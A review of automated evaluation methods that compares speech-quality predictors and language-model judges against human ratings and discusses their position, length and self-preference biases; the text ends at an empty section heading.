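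Viewers can agree fairly well on whether objects in a video stay consistent, move continuously and obey physics. Trained annotators rated these qualities in *MotionInsight* (2026) with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.74. Metrics can also match human judgments better when people are asked about one quality at a time. In *Beyond Prompt Imitation* (2026), ten people compared 128 pairs of videos, and the motion metrics agreed with them 7% to 12% more on a question about motion than on one about overall fidelity.

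### Speech: predicting what listeners would say

Speech researchers often use neural networks that estimate a recording's mean opinion score without comparing it to a reference recording. The most widely known, UTMOS, performed best in the first VoiceMOS Challenge, a 2022 competition to predict listeners' ratings. Researchers increasingly report such estimates instead of running listening tests, as *Investigating Human-Model Discrepancies in Speech Quality Assessment via Acoustic and Prosodic Perturbations* (2026) notes.

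The organisers have made the challenge harder over time. *TTSOps* (2025) describes earlier rounds in which predictors trained on English had to rate Chinese speech, or tell apart systems that all sounded highly natural. After a 2025 round on music and general audio, the organisers returned to speech because participants said the main problems there remained unsolved. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2026* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 18 teams, most of which beat the organisers' baselines.

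One part of the 2026 challenge used six systems that clean up noisy recordings. Listeners rated each cleaned recording from 1 to 5 and also compared pairs of systems on the same recording. The highest correlation any entry achieved was 0.78 with the ratings but only 0.49 with the comparisons. A predictor can match the ratings partly by detecting how noisy the original recording was, much as a translation metric can track the difficulty of the source sentence, but that doesn't help it compare two systems on the same recording. Small differences are also harder for listeners to judge, and the entries predicted the winner more often when listeners heard a larger difference.

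Even 0.78 may be too high an estimate for new systems, because teams received human ratings for other recordings from the same six systems. The entry that did best on the ratings used this data to weight the 29 scores it combined.

UTMOS can match listeners' ratings less closely on speech unlike its training data. *Objective Evaluation of Prosody and Intelligibility in Speech Synthesis* (2025) found that its scores correlated highly with listeners' ratings on VoiceMOS recordings, which resemble its training data, but notably less on another dataset, SOMOS. *Layer-wise Analysis for Quality of Multilingual Synthesized Speech* (2025) tested UTMOS and other predictors on several languages. Some did well on languages absent from their training data, but none did so consistently.

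UTMOS can still be useful for ranking systems. In *Neural networks for Text-to-Speech evaluation* (2026), its rank correlation with listeners' average scores for whole systems was 0.81. A competing predictor came closer to the scores themselves, but its linear correlation with them was 0.57, compared with 0.84 for UTMOS. A predictor that comes close to listeners' scores in one test may not do so in the next, because listeners' scores for a system depend on which other systems are in the test.

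*Beyond Naturalness* (Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested which faults the predictors detect, using 860 synthetic recordings, many with a deliberate error. Some had the wrong sound in a word or a pause in the wrong place, as in "I dropped my, keys". Others had glitches or an unnatural speed. Three linguists judged every recording. UTMOSv2, the successor to UTMOS, had a Kendall's tau of 0.39 with their verdicts on speed and 0.31 on glitches, but 0.00 on wrong sounds and −0.02 on misplaced pauses. None of the predictors significantly detected wrong sounds, wrong word stress or misplaced pauses.

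The predictors' scores may partly reflect how the researchers made the errors. The researchers made the glitches and speed changes by editing the audio, which can leave traces, but made the wrong sounds and pauses by changing the text or phonetic instructions. Either way, a developer who relies on these predictors could release a voice that sounds clean but mispronounces words.

Distances between sets offer an alternative for speech too. Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell (2025), in *TTSDS2*, measure how far a system's recordings are from real speech and from the nearest of several kinds of noise, using features for the speaker's voice, rhythm and pitch, intelligibility and general sound. For each feature,

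score = 100 × distance to noise / (distance to real speech + distance to noise)

A system nine times as far from noise as from real speech would score 90. The final score is the average of the scores for the four groups of features. Because the score combines many features, 50 to 100 recordings per system are enough.

To test the speech metric TTSDS2, 200 listeners rated 20 text-to-speech systems from 2022 to 2024 on clean audiobook readings, noisy readings, YouTube speech and children's conversations. Of the 16 metrics compared, only TTSDS2 had a rank correlation above 0.5 with every type of rating in all four settings, and its average was 0.67. Its developers ran the comparison, but they had finalized its features before checking them against the listeners' ratings.

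TTSDS2's top five systems were also the listeners' top five for naturalness, in a different order. Its largest errors were among lower-ranked systems. GPTSoVITS ranked sixth on TTSDS2 but fourteenth for naturalness, though listeners ranked it fifth for similarity to the speaker's voice. TTSDS2 includes speaker similarity in its average, so the overall score could mislead a developer who cares only about naturalness.

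## Language-model judges tested against people

Researchers who use a language model to judge chatbots often defend the choice by saying that such judges agree with people more than 80% of the time. That figure comes from a 2023 test that left out ties and included some very weak chatbots. When the chatbots are closer in quality, recent judges agree with individual voters much less often. Some of these judges still rank whole systems almost as voters do, but others get the ranking badly wrong. Developers need human ratings to find out how well their own judge ranks systems.

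### Where the 80% figure comes from

MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, such as writing, maths and coding, and each question has a follow-up. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models, ranging from LLaMA-13B, which was not trained as a chatbot, to GPT-4. They recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if its two verdicts conflicted. The table shows agreement on answers to the initial questions, with the number of votes compared in brackets.

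| | Counting ties | Leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% (1,343) | 85% (859) |
| Two people | 63% (721) | 81% (479) |
| Random guessing | 33% | 50% |

The 85% therefore covers only 64% of the comparisons. In the other 36%, GPT-4 or the person called a tie, and the figures imply that both did so in only about a third of those cases.

Leaving out ties also gives GPT-4 a small advantage over people. Its least certain verdicts tended to change with the order of the answers, so they were counted as ties and excluded. People judged each pair only once, so their uncertain verdicts weren't filtered out in this way. Excluding ties also makes the differences between judges look smaller. On 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 matched voters 87% of the time without ties, and the weaker GPT-3.5 matched them 83% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 64% and 54%.

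Agreement also depended on how closely matched the two models were. It was about 70% for pairs with similar win rates and nearly 100% for the most lopsided pairs, so the same judge would show higher agreement in a test with more lopsided pairs.

GPT-4 was less reliable at judging mathematics. In 20 verdicts on ten questions, it accepted a wrong answer 14 times, though it could solve at least one of the problems when asked separately. The researchers then had GPT-4 solve each problem first and added its solution to the judging prompt, which cut the failures to three.

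### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers, collecting about 541,000 judgments. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, along with JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness, and RewardBench, which has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

| Benchmark | Raw agreement | Kappa | Average drop from raw agreement to kappa |
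|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 79–85% | 0.38–0.51 | 39 points |
| JudgeBench | 65–96% | 0.27–0.88 | 24 points |
| RewardBench | 83–96% | 0.62–0.90 | 10 points |

On MT-Bench, the drop from raw agreement to kappa ranged from 33.8 to 41.3 points, partly because the raw figure leaves out ties. Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges tell good answers from bad ones. But agreement between people falls by a similar amount. Two people agreed on 63% of MT-Bench comparisons when ties counted, which gives a kappa of about 0.45 if chance agreement is one third. Some judges' kappas are higher than that and some are lower, so by this measure a typical judge agrees with a person about as well as another person does.

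Disagreement among people also limits how well MT-Bench can separate good judges from mediocre ones. If two people who agree 81% of the time make independent errors at the same rate, even a perfect judge would match either of them on only 89% of comparisons, and the best judge had already reached 85%. Three successive OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, had nearly identical kappas on MT-Bench (0.45, 0.45 and 0.46) but improved from 0.31 to 0.49 to 0.61 on JudgeBench.

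Judges' rankings also changed between benchmarks, by up to 14 positions according to the paper's abstract and 15 according to its full table. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Its MT-Bench rank means little, because neighbouring judges there differed by only about 0.006 in kappa, less than the sampling error of roughly 0.015. Its JudgeBench rank is more informative, because it picked the correct answer in 66% of pairs, compared with 96% for the best judge. A judge can therefore share people's preferences and still be poor at recognising correct answers. Norman and colleagues recommend testing a judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preference and one on correctness. They turned off or restricted most models' built-in reasoning, so the same models might do better in normal use.

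Judges can agree more closely with people when people agree more with one another. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), human annotators had an average kappa of 0.80 with one another, and 27 of 54 judges reached the study's top tier, which includes judges whose kappa is close to the human average. One of the 27 had a kappa of 0.77. Bavaresco (2025) tested 11 judges on 20 evaluation tasks and recommends checking a judge against human ratings for each new task. Asking judges to reason step by step did not reliably improve their agreement with people.

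### Judges as rankers of systems

In JuStRank, the largest test of how well judges rank whole systems, Gera and colleagues had judges score 63 systems' answers to 500 difficult prompts, then compared the resulting rankings with Chatbot Arena's. The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B, reached a tau of 0.83, so it put about 91% of pairs of systems in the same order as Chatbot Arena. Some reward models with only 8 billion parameters did almost as well.

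How the researchers asked the judge for a verdict mattered nearly as much as which model they used. They tried a score from 0 to 100, five labels from "very bad" to "very good", the probability that the judge would say "yes" when asked if the answer was good, and a comparison with an older GPT-4 model's answer. The numerical scores and the labels gave the best rankings, although many researchers recommend comparisons. Judges that were good at picking the better of two answers in RewardBench did not always rank systems well.

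Judges also made some of the same mistakes about particular systems. Most overrated Athene-70B, often placing it first. GPT-4-0613 was 27th in the voters' ranking, but its median rank among the judges was 38th.

JuStRank had two weaknesses as a test. The public voting data did not include the prompts or answers, so judges and voters rated answers to different prompts. The systems also varied widely in quality, which makes ranking easier. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should test judges on systems of similar capability, because those are the systems developers usually compare.

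Han and Kim avoided the first problem by showing judges the same answers that voters had seen. They finalized their hypotheses, prompt and analysis code before collecting the main results. They started from a public release of 135,634 Arena votes and kept those where a visitor had asked a single question and picked a winner. From these they selected 4,000 votes covering 33 pairs drawn from nine systems. Five judges from three providers saw each pair of answers in both orders, and a verdict counted as a win only if the judge picked the same answer both times.

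Voters had a statistically significant favourite in 23 of the 33 pairs of systems. The last column shows how many of these 23 pairs also had a significant favourite according to the judge, and how often that favourite matched the voters'.

| Judge | Kappa | Tau | Matches with the voters' favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
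| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 of 14 |

Han and Kim predicted that judges would often disagree with individual votes but still rank the systems well, with a median kappa below 0.6 and a median tau above 0.8. The median kappa was low, as predicted, at 0.22, but the median tau was only 0.67. Results were similar for English and other languages.

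The kappas are low partly because judges could call a tie but the sample included only votes with a winner, so every tie counted as a disagreement. If each judge picked the two sides about equally often, the published figures imply that Flash-Lite matched the voter in about 70% of the cases where it picked a winner, Sonnet in 64% and Luna in 54%. GPT-4 reached 87% in 2023, but the systems in that test ranged from Dolly-12B to GPT-4. Han and Kim's nine systems were much closer in quality, which made the choice harder for both voters and judges.

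### What a second provider's judge adds

A developer without human votes might check one judge's conclusion against that of a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this with Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna. On average, a single judge's conclusion matched the voters' for 80% of the 23 pairs of systems, and when two judges agreed, their conclusion matched the voters' 90% of the time.

Requiring two judges to agree helped only by filtering out Luna's mistakes. Luna alone was right in seven of its 14 conclusions. When either Haiku or Flash-Lite had to agree with it, seven of the remaining eight conclusions were right, but 15 of the 23 pairs had no conclusion. Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree with each other didn't help, because they were right on the same 22 pairs and wrong on the same one. Without human votes, the developer cannot tell whether the second judge is removing errors or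 repeating them.

The gain might not appear with other judges, since it depends entirely on Luna. Luna also ran with its reasoning turned off, which may have hurt its results, although Haiku matched voters well without reasoning. Han and Kim had planned to use a sixth judge but dropped it after seeing the Anthropic models' results. They say they dropped it because they did not open another hosting account. The study has only one vote for each pair of answers, which makes it impossible to tell a judge's mistake from a voter's.

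### Medical advice

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model judges on answers to questions from Rwandan community health workers. Five language models and a group of local clinicians had written the answers. Six other clinicians rated 524 question–answer pairs from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, including accuracy, possible harm and understanding of the local context. Two clinicians scored each answer and discussed any scores that differed by more than a point.

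Five language models then scored the answers on the same criteria. A judge counted as matching the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude 4.1 Opus matched them on four of the eleven criteria, MedGemma on three, GPT-5 on two, Gemini 2.5 Pro on one and GPT-OSS on none. Gemini was too lenient on eight criteria, and GPT-5 was too harsh on eight.

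This test compares average scores, so a judge that is consistently too harsh or too lenient could fail it and still rank the answers well. Agreement between individual raters is a better indicator of ranking, but it was also low. Models agreed more with one another (average weighted kappa 0.53) than with clinicians (0.22). The average between two clinicians was 0.32.

On potential for demographic bias, the judges gave almost every answer full marks, while the clinicians' scores varied. Whether or not the judges were right, their scores were of little use for ranking answers on that criterion. Four of the five judges' scores were also further from the clinicians' when the answers were in Kinyarwanda instead of English, though this comparison used only 108 pairs. Judges are attractive because they cost less than clinicians. The most expensive judge cost about $0.12 per answer, compared with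 $9.17 for a clinician.

Other medical studies have found much closer agreement. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge and physicians sorted an AI system's replies to surgical patients into four categories. They agreed 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85. According to *Artificial Authority*, a review of language-model judges in healthcare, judges can come close to clinicians when the criteria describe observable properties. For subtler qualities such as harm or empathy, human raters disagree with one another, which limits how accurate any judge can appear.

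Williams and colleagues make a similar comparison with HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark on which GPT-4.1 reportedly matched clinicians on all 34 criteria. HealthBench judges check whether an answer meets requirements written for each case, such as naming the right dose, while judges in the Rwandan study rated general qualities on a five-point scale. This difference may explain much of the gap, but the studies also used different judges and data.

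### Why nine judges can be worth two

A common remedy for an unreliable judge is to take the majority vote of several. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, the majority is right 78% of the time, but if they always make the same errors, it is still right only 70% of the time.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much judges' errors overlap. The study used nine models from seven families and three sets of short reasoning questions. In two sets, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose between two hypotheses. Each question had labels from 100 people, and the majority label served as the correct answer.

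Suppose the errors of k judges each have variance σ², and any two judges' errors have correlation φ. The variance of the judges' average error is then

(σ² / k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For n independent judges it would be σ² / n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

On the first set of questions, called MNLI, the average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. Five were already equivalent to about two. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

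Kohli also ran the panel on 1,000 pairs from RewardBench. The last column gives the majority's estimated accuracy if the judges had the same individual error rates but erred independently.

| Test | Effective judges | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
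| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI questions. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. Even when the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Choosing judges from different companies did not make their errors independent. The three pairs of judges with the most similar errors all came from different companies, and a panel of the best judge from each of the seven families was equivalent to only 1.93 independent judges. Changing the prompt's wording made almost no difference, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made the errors slightly more alike. Weighting the more accurate judges more heavily barely helped.

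The comparison with the best single judge is a little unfair to panels, because Kohli needed the human labels to identify that judge. On MNLI, the judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, so the panel beat a randomly picked judge by an average of 4.5 points. A panel therefore makes sense for a developer without human labels, but a developer who has some may do better by using them to pick one good judge.

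Ambiguous sentences do not explain most of the judges' shared errors. On the 179 MNLI questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. Some of the shared errors may still be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the majority label is only the most popular answer. Open-ended tasks might give different results.

Han and Kim found a similar pattern in chatbot comparisons. Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna all picked a winner in 2,351 cases, and all three disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of them, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. Voters' mistakes can produce the same pattern, because if voters picked the worse answer 16% of the time, three perfect judges would all disagree with them in 16% of cases. Averaging many votes reduces this problem, and all three judges reached the same wrong conclusion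 on only one of the 23 pairs of systems with a clear favourite. A majority vote of all five judges had a tau of 0.78, compared with 0.89 for both Haiku and Flash-Lite.

In the Rwandan study, a simple average of the five judges' scores matched the clinicians on only one criterion, fewer than Claude did alone. Williams and colleagues then weighted the judges to bring the combined scores as close as possible to the clinicians', which raised the number of matches to five criteria. They fitted and tested the weights on the same clinician scores, so the weighted panel might do worse on new answers.

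### When judges and people disagree

An automated judge may be right when it disagrees with people. When a voter on MT-Bench disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed the voter GPT-4's explanation. Voters called the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 was right, because a fluent explanation can persuade people when it is wrong.

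Better evidence comes from comparing the studies by Han and Kim and by Norman and colleagues. Haiku matched Arena voters better than the larger Opus and Sonnet models. On JudgeBench, where the labels reflect correctness, Haiku was right 83% of the time, while earlier versions of Sonnet and Opus were right 92% and 96%. Larger models may therefore disagree with voters partly because they give more weight to correctness. *Who Defines "Best"?* found that voters sometimes prefer wrong answers to mathematical prompts. Han and Kim mentioned this explanation but did not test it.

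Voter error cannot explain every disagreement between judges and people, because judges also disagree with one another. In Han and Kim's data, Luna scored Anthropic's systems 0.25 higher than voters did, on a scale where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, while Haiku scored them 0.10 lower. Whatever score the systems deserved, at least one of the two judges was further from it than the voters were. Correctness labels can show which judge is right about a maths problem. Medical advice is harder to check because, as Williams and colleagues point out, clinical guidelines leave many cases to individual judgment.

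Another defence of judges is that most disagreements concern answers of nearly equal quality, so they matter little. On MT-Bench, agreement rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the models became less evenly matched, which supports this. Han and Kim also cite a 2026 study by Brocai and Becker that found the same pattern when judges ranked texts. If 60% of voters prefer one answer and 40% the other, even a judge that always picks the majority's choice will match only 60% of individual votes.

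Near-ties can therefore explain much of the low agreement on single comparisons, but not all the errors in ranking. Of the 23 pairs of systems where voters had a clear favourite, Luna picked the wrong system in seven, while Opus picked the wrong one in two and had no clear favourite in six. Near-ties also matter because developers often have to choose between two similar versions of the same model, and a judge's slight bias towards one can outweigh the real difference between them.

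## Experiments on what biases a language-model judge

Comparing a judge with a human panel shows how often the two disagree, but not why. To find a cause, researchers change one feature, such as the order of two answers, and check whether the verdict changes when it shouldn't. Order still strongly affects the verdicts of some recent judges. Many judges also favour their own answers, though much less than early studies suggested. Answer length now seems to have little effect, but the evidence for that is weaker.

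### Position

When researchers swap the order of the two answers a judge compares, the answers stay the same, so a changed verdict must come from the order or from randomness in the judge.

When a judge sees each pair of answers in both orders, it should pick each position half the time if it is unbiased. Norman and colleagues measured position bias as the difference between a judge's actual rate and one half. On MT-Bench, it ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which therefore picked one of the two positions about 69% of the time. A judge that prefers the same answer in both orders picks each position once, so only pairs whose verdict changes with the order can cause an imbalance. If Qwen never called a tie, its verdict changed with the order in at least 38% of pairs.

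A judge can have position bias and still give nearly the same judgments over repeated runs. Qwen's agreement with itself was 0.992, the highest of the 16 judges tested for repeatability. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.988 with a position bias of 0.125. Norman and colleagues therefore recommend checking for position bias before calling a judge reliable because its judgments are repeatable.

The order of the answers tends to matter more when the choice is hard. Swapping the order changed a median of 9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, the harder test. For GPT-4o-mini, the share rose from 13% to 38%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models compare answers of nearly equal quality. Their figures imply that Claude Sonnet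 4.5 kept the same winner after the swap in about 84% of pairs, and Llama 3.1 8B in about 16%.

The standard remedy is to record a tie when the judge gives conflicting verdicts in the two orders. This removes the bias towards one position, but it requires twice as many judgments and leaves many pairs without a winner. For GPT-4o-mini on JudgeBench, that could be 38% of pairs, probably including the hardest ones.

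### Length

Early judges had a reputation for rewarding long answers. This was a problem for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, because developers could raise a win rate by making their model wordier. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues introduced a length-controlled win rate. They fitted a statistical model that predicts the judge's verdict partly from the difference in length, then calculated what the win rate would be if the lengths were equal. For example, if a model wins 60% of its comparisons (0.41 in log-odds) and its extra length accounts for 0.30 of that 0.41, the remaining 0.11 corresponds to a length-controlled win rate of 53%.

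Correcting for length can unfairly lower a longer answer's score. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) collected scores from people and from nine language-model judges for 5,364 answers. The judges scored longer answers higher, but this preference effectively disappeared once the researchers accounted for the human scores. People had apparently rated the longer answers higher too, so correcting for length alone would have marked down answers that people thought were better.

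Norman and colleagues found almost no length effect in their 21 judges. The correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was at most 0.0103, and they conclude that length is a much smaller practical concern than it was in 2023. However, they tested no judge from 2023, and they compared their correlation with a different quantity, the share of variance that earlier studies had attributed to style and length. They also relied on existing differences in length. A more direct test would pad an answer without adding content and count how often the padded version wins.

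### Why choosing one's own answer proves little

Self-preference is harder to isolate, because researchers can't change who wrote an answer without changing the answer. A model that often picks its own answers isn't necessarily biased. If its answers are better on 70 of 100 prompts, a perfect judge would also pick them 70 times.

In *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-72B underrated its own answers relative to the combined verdicts of three other models, which served as the reference. Judging its answers against those of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen gave itself a win rate of 52.3%, while the three models gave it 54.5%. Llama gave Qwen 50.0%, so a comparison of Qwen's and Llama's verdicts alone would suggest mild self-preference by Qwen.

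Questions with known answers give a more reliable test of whether a judge is right to prefer its own output. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven fixed opponents on competition maths, MMLU and short programming tasks. In maths pairs with exactly one correct answer, when the largest Qwen and Llama judges chose their own solution, it was correct at least 95% of the time, so most of their preference for themselves was legitimate.

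The same judges did much worse when their own answer was wrong. When Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and its opponent was right, it still chose its own answer in 86% of maths pairs and 73% of MMLU pairs. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong they tended to choose their own answer more often.

### Comparing a judge's own mistakes with other models' mistakes

Even sticking to a wrong answer is not proof of self-preference. A model that makes a mistake may find the same mistake convincing in another model's answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They took cases where the judge's own answer was worse than the opponent's, replaced it with another model's inferior answer to the same question, and asked the judge to choose again. Their measure of self-preference is

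P(judge chooses its own inferior answer) − P(judge chooses another model's inferior answer)

with the same opponent in both comparisons. The table gives some of their results. The third column follows from the published differences.

| Judge and task | Chooses its own inferior answer | Chooses another model's inferior answer | Difference (points) | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 | 58 |
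| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 | 145 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, maths | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 | 50 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 | 104 |

Without the control, Llama 3.1 8B would appear to favour itself on about a third of the MMLU questions it got wrong, but this apparent bias disappears entirely with the control. The last row concerns a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues, which had linked GPT models' preference for their own summaries to their ability to recognise their own writing. In the new test, GPT-4 was more likely to choose another model's inferior summary than its own.

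Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies in this way, with 37,448 comparisons in all. The control explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and only 51% of the initial findings stayed statistically significant.

These figures don't show that self-preference is nearly always an illusion. In the average, negative results for some judges offset large positive results for others. Strong models also make few mistakes, which can leave too little data for a finding to stay significant. With only 29 maths questions, Qwen2.5-7B's difference of 9.4 points just missed the usual significance threshold.

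The substitute answers may also have been less convincing than the judge's own, so the researchers repeated the test with substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were consistent with the main ones. The check is less conclusive for open-ended tasks, where the labels for inferior answers came from other language models.

### Answers of equal quality and human scores

Yang and colleagues did not need correct answers because they compared answers of about equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 models' answers to 100 AlpacaEval prompts on a scale from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equal ones from other models, in both orders. The researchers measured how often each model chose its own answer both times, then subtracted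 how often it chose a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own.

Eight judges favoured themselves, nine favoured other models and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest score, 0.307, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lowest, −0.229.

The pairs were only roughly equal, because the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on a typical answer, about twice the 0.25 limit. The subtraction also doesn't remove general preferences for length or style, although Yang and colleagues expected it to. In pairs from other models, either answer is equally likely to be the designated one, so a preference for long answers helps the designated answer as often as it hurts it. But if the judge writes long answers, the same preference makes it choose its own more often. LongCat may therefore just prefer the kind of answer it writes. That would still inflate its score in a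 ranking, but hiding the author's name wouldn't help.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues used human scores as the reference. Three trained annotators rated every answer on qualities such as completeness and faithfulness, and the researchers fitted a regression of the form

judge's score = leniency + slope × human score + bonus for own answers + bonus for own family

The first two terms allow for a judge that scores more harshly than people or uses less of the scale. The family bonus applies to other models from the same developer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings warranted, while Llama 3 8B scored its own lower. GPT and Claude judges also gave a family bonus. These effects were small, but most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1, and a bonus of about 0.02 was as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

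Noise in the human scores may have inflated the bonuses. A noisy score only partly controls for quality, so if a judge's own answers are better, some of that advantage will look like favouritism. A difference in taste between judges and people would have a similar effect.

### Where the conclusions conflict

The studies disagree about whether larger models are fairer judges. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that they are. They measured self-preference as the win rate a judge gives itself minus the win rate three reference models give it. Among the base versions of Llama 3.1, which had not been trained as chatbots, the 8B model overrated itself by 21.6 points and the 70B model by 0.4. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that stronger models show a greater preference for their own answers when those answers are wrong, and in Roytburg and colleagues' controlled results, self-preference also tended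 to be higher in larger models.

Part of the conflict comes from random judging. The 8B model gave itself 49.5% of the wins, while the reference models gave it 27.9%. Choosing winners at random would have given it 50% and produced almost the same 22 points of apparent self-preference. The model may have been a poor judge with no preference for itself.

The rest may come from what the studies count. Suppose a judge's answers are better on 80 of 100 prompts, and it chooses its own answer on 72 of those 80 and on 8 of the other 20. It gives itself the correct win rate of 80%, but it wrongly chose its own answer on 40% of the prompts where it should have lost. Chen, Wang and colleagues would record no bias, while Chen, Wei and colleagues would record 40%. The first measure is more useful for ranking two systems, and the second for using the judge to catch its own errors.

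The evidence on reasoning also conflicts. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before the verdict, and even less often when the reasoning was long. With the control for other models' mistakes, the benefit became inconsistent, and Qwen judges seemed to favour themselves more. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that one reasoning model overrated itself by 4.8 points and another by 0.6, compared with 2.6 for an ordinary model of the same size. Reasoning may mainly help a judge notice mistakes, whether its own or another model's.

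Even the direction of a judge's measured self-preference can depend on the method. With AlpacaEval prompts, Llama 3.1 8B favoured its own answers in studies by Chen, Wang and colleagues and by Roytburg and colleagues, but slightly favoured other answers in a study by Yang and colleagues. The order of the answers decided most of its verdicts in Yang and colleagues' study, so its score there provides little evidence about self-preference.

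### Remedies for self-preference

The simplest remedy is to use a judge that did not write any of the answers. Because of the family effect, it should also come from a different developer than the systems it ranks. Such a judge may still favour answers that resemble its own. Where human scores exist, Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest estimating the bonuses and subtracting them, though the accuracy of this correction depends on how well those scores measure quality.

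Another approach is to rewrite all the answers in one style. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 do this, the base Llama 3.1 8B's apparent self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. The win rate it gave itself hardly changed, from 49.5% to 49.8%, but the win rate the reference models gave it rose from 30.8% to 42.6%. Rewriting had made the two models' answers harder to tell apart, which is a drawback when the goal is to rank them.

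Yang and colleagues changed the judging prompt so that the judge had to choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The majority of the five choices decided the winner. Among the judges with a large bias, this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

### The grading scale

When a judge scores answers one at a time, the developer has to choose a scale. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested three scales on 150 items from six benchmarks, with tasks such as rating summaries, toxicity and sentence similarity. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored every item on each scale, and could give fractional scores. The table shows the agreement between the average human score and the average model score, measured by intraclass correlation.

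| Scale | All six benchmarks | MT-Bench | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.517 | 0.582 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.570 | 0.463 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.470 | 0.567 |

Judges agreed best with people when they scored from 0 to 5, both overall and on four of the six benchmarks. A scale of 0 to 10 worked best on MT-Bench, and 0 to 100 worked best for sentence similarity. With only 25 items per benchmark, some of these differences could be chance. The choice of judge mattered more than the scale. On the 0 to 5 scale, agreement with people was 0.816 for GPT-4o and 0.596 for Mistral 7B.

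The students changed the scale and the model together, so the results don't show which one caused the differences. Li and colleagues separately compared each model with itself, which gives clearer evidence of the scale's effect. They converted each model's scores on the three scales to a common range and measured how well they matched. On MT-Bench, the agreement was 0.868 for Llama 3.3 70B but only 0.479 for Mistral 7B.

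A developer can start with a 0-to-5 scale, check the judge's scores against a few human scores for the task, and then keep the scale fixed. The statistic used here also penalises uniform harshness, which doesn't change rankings, so the scale that brings scores closest to people's may not be the one that ranks systems best.

### Asking the same judge again

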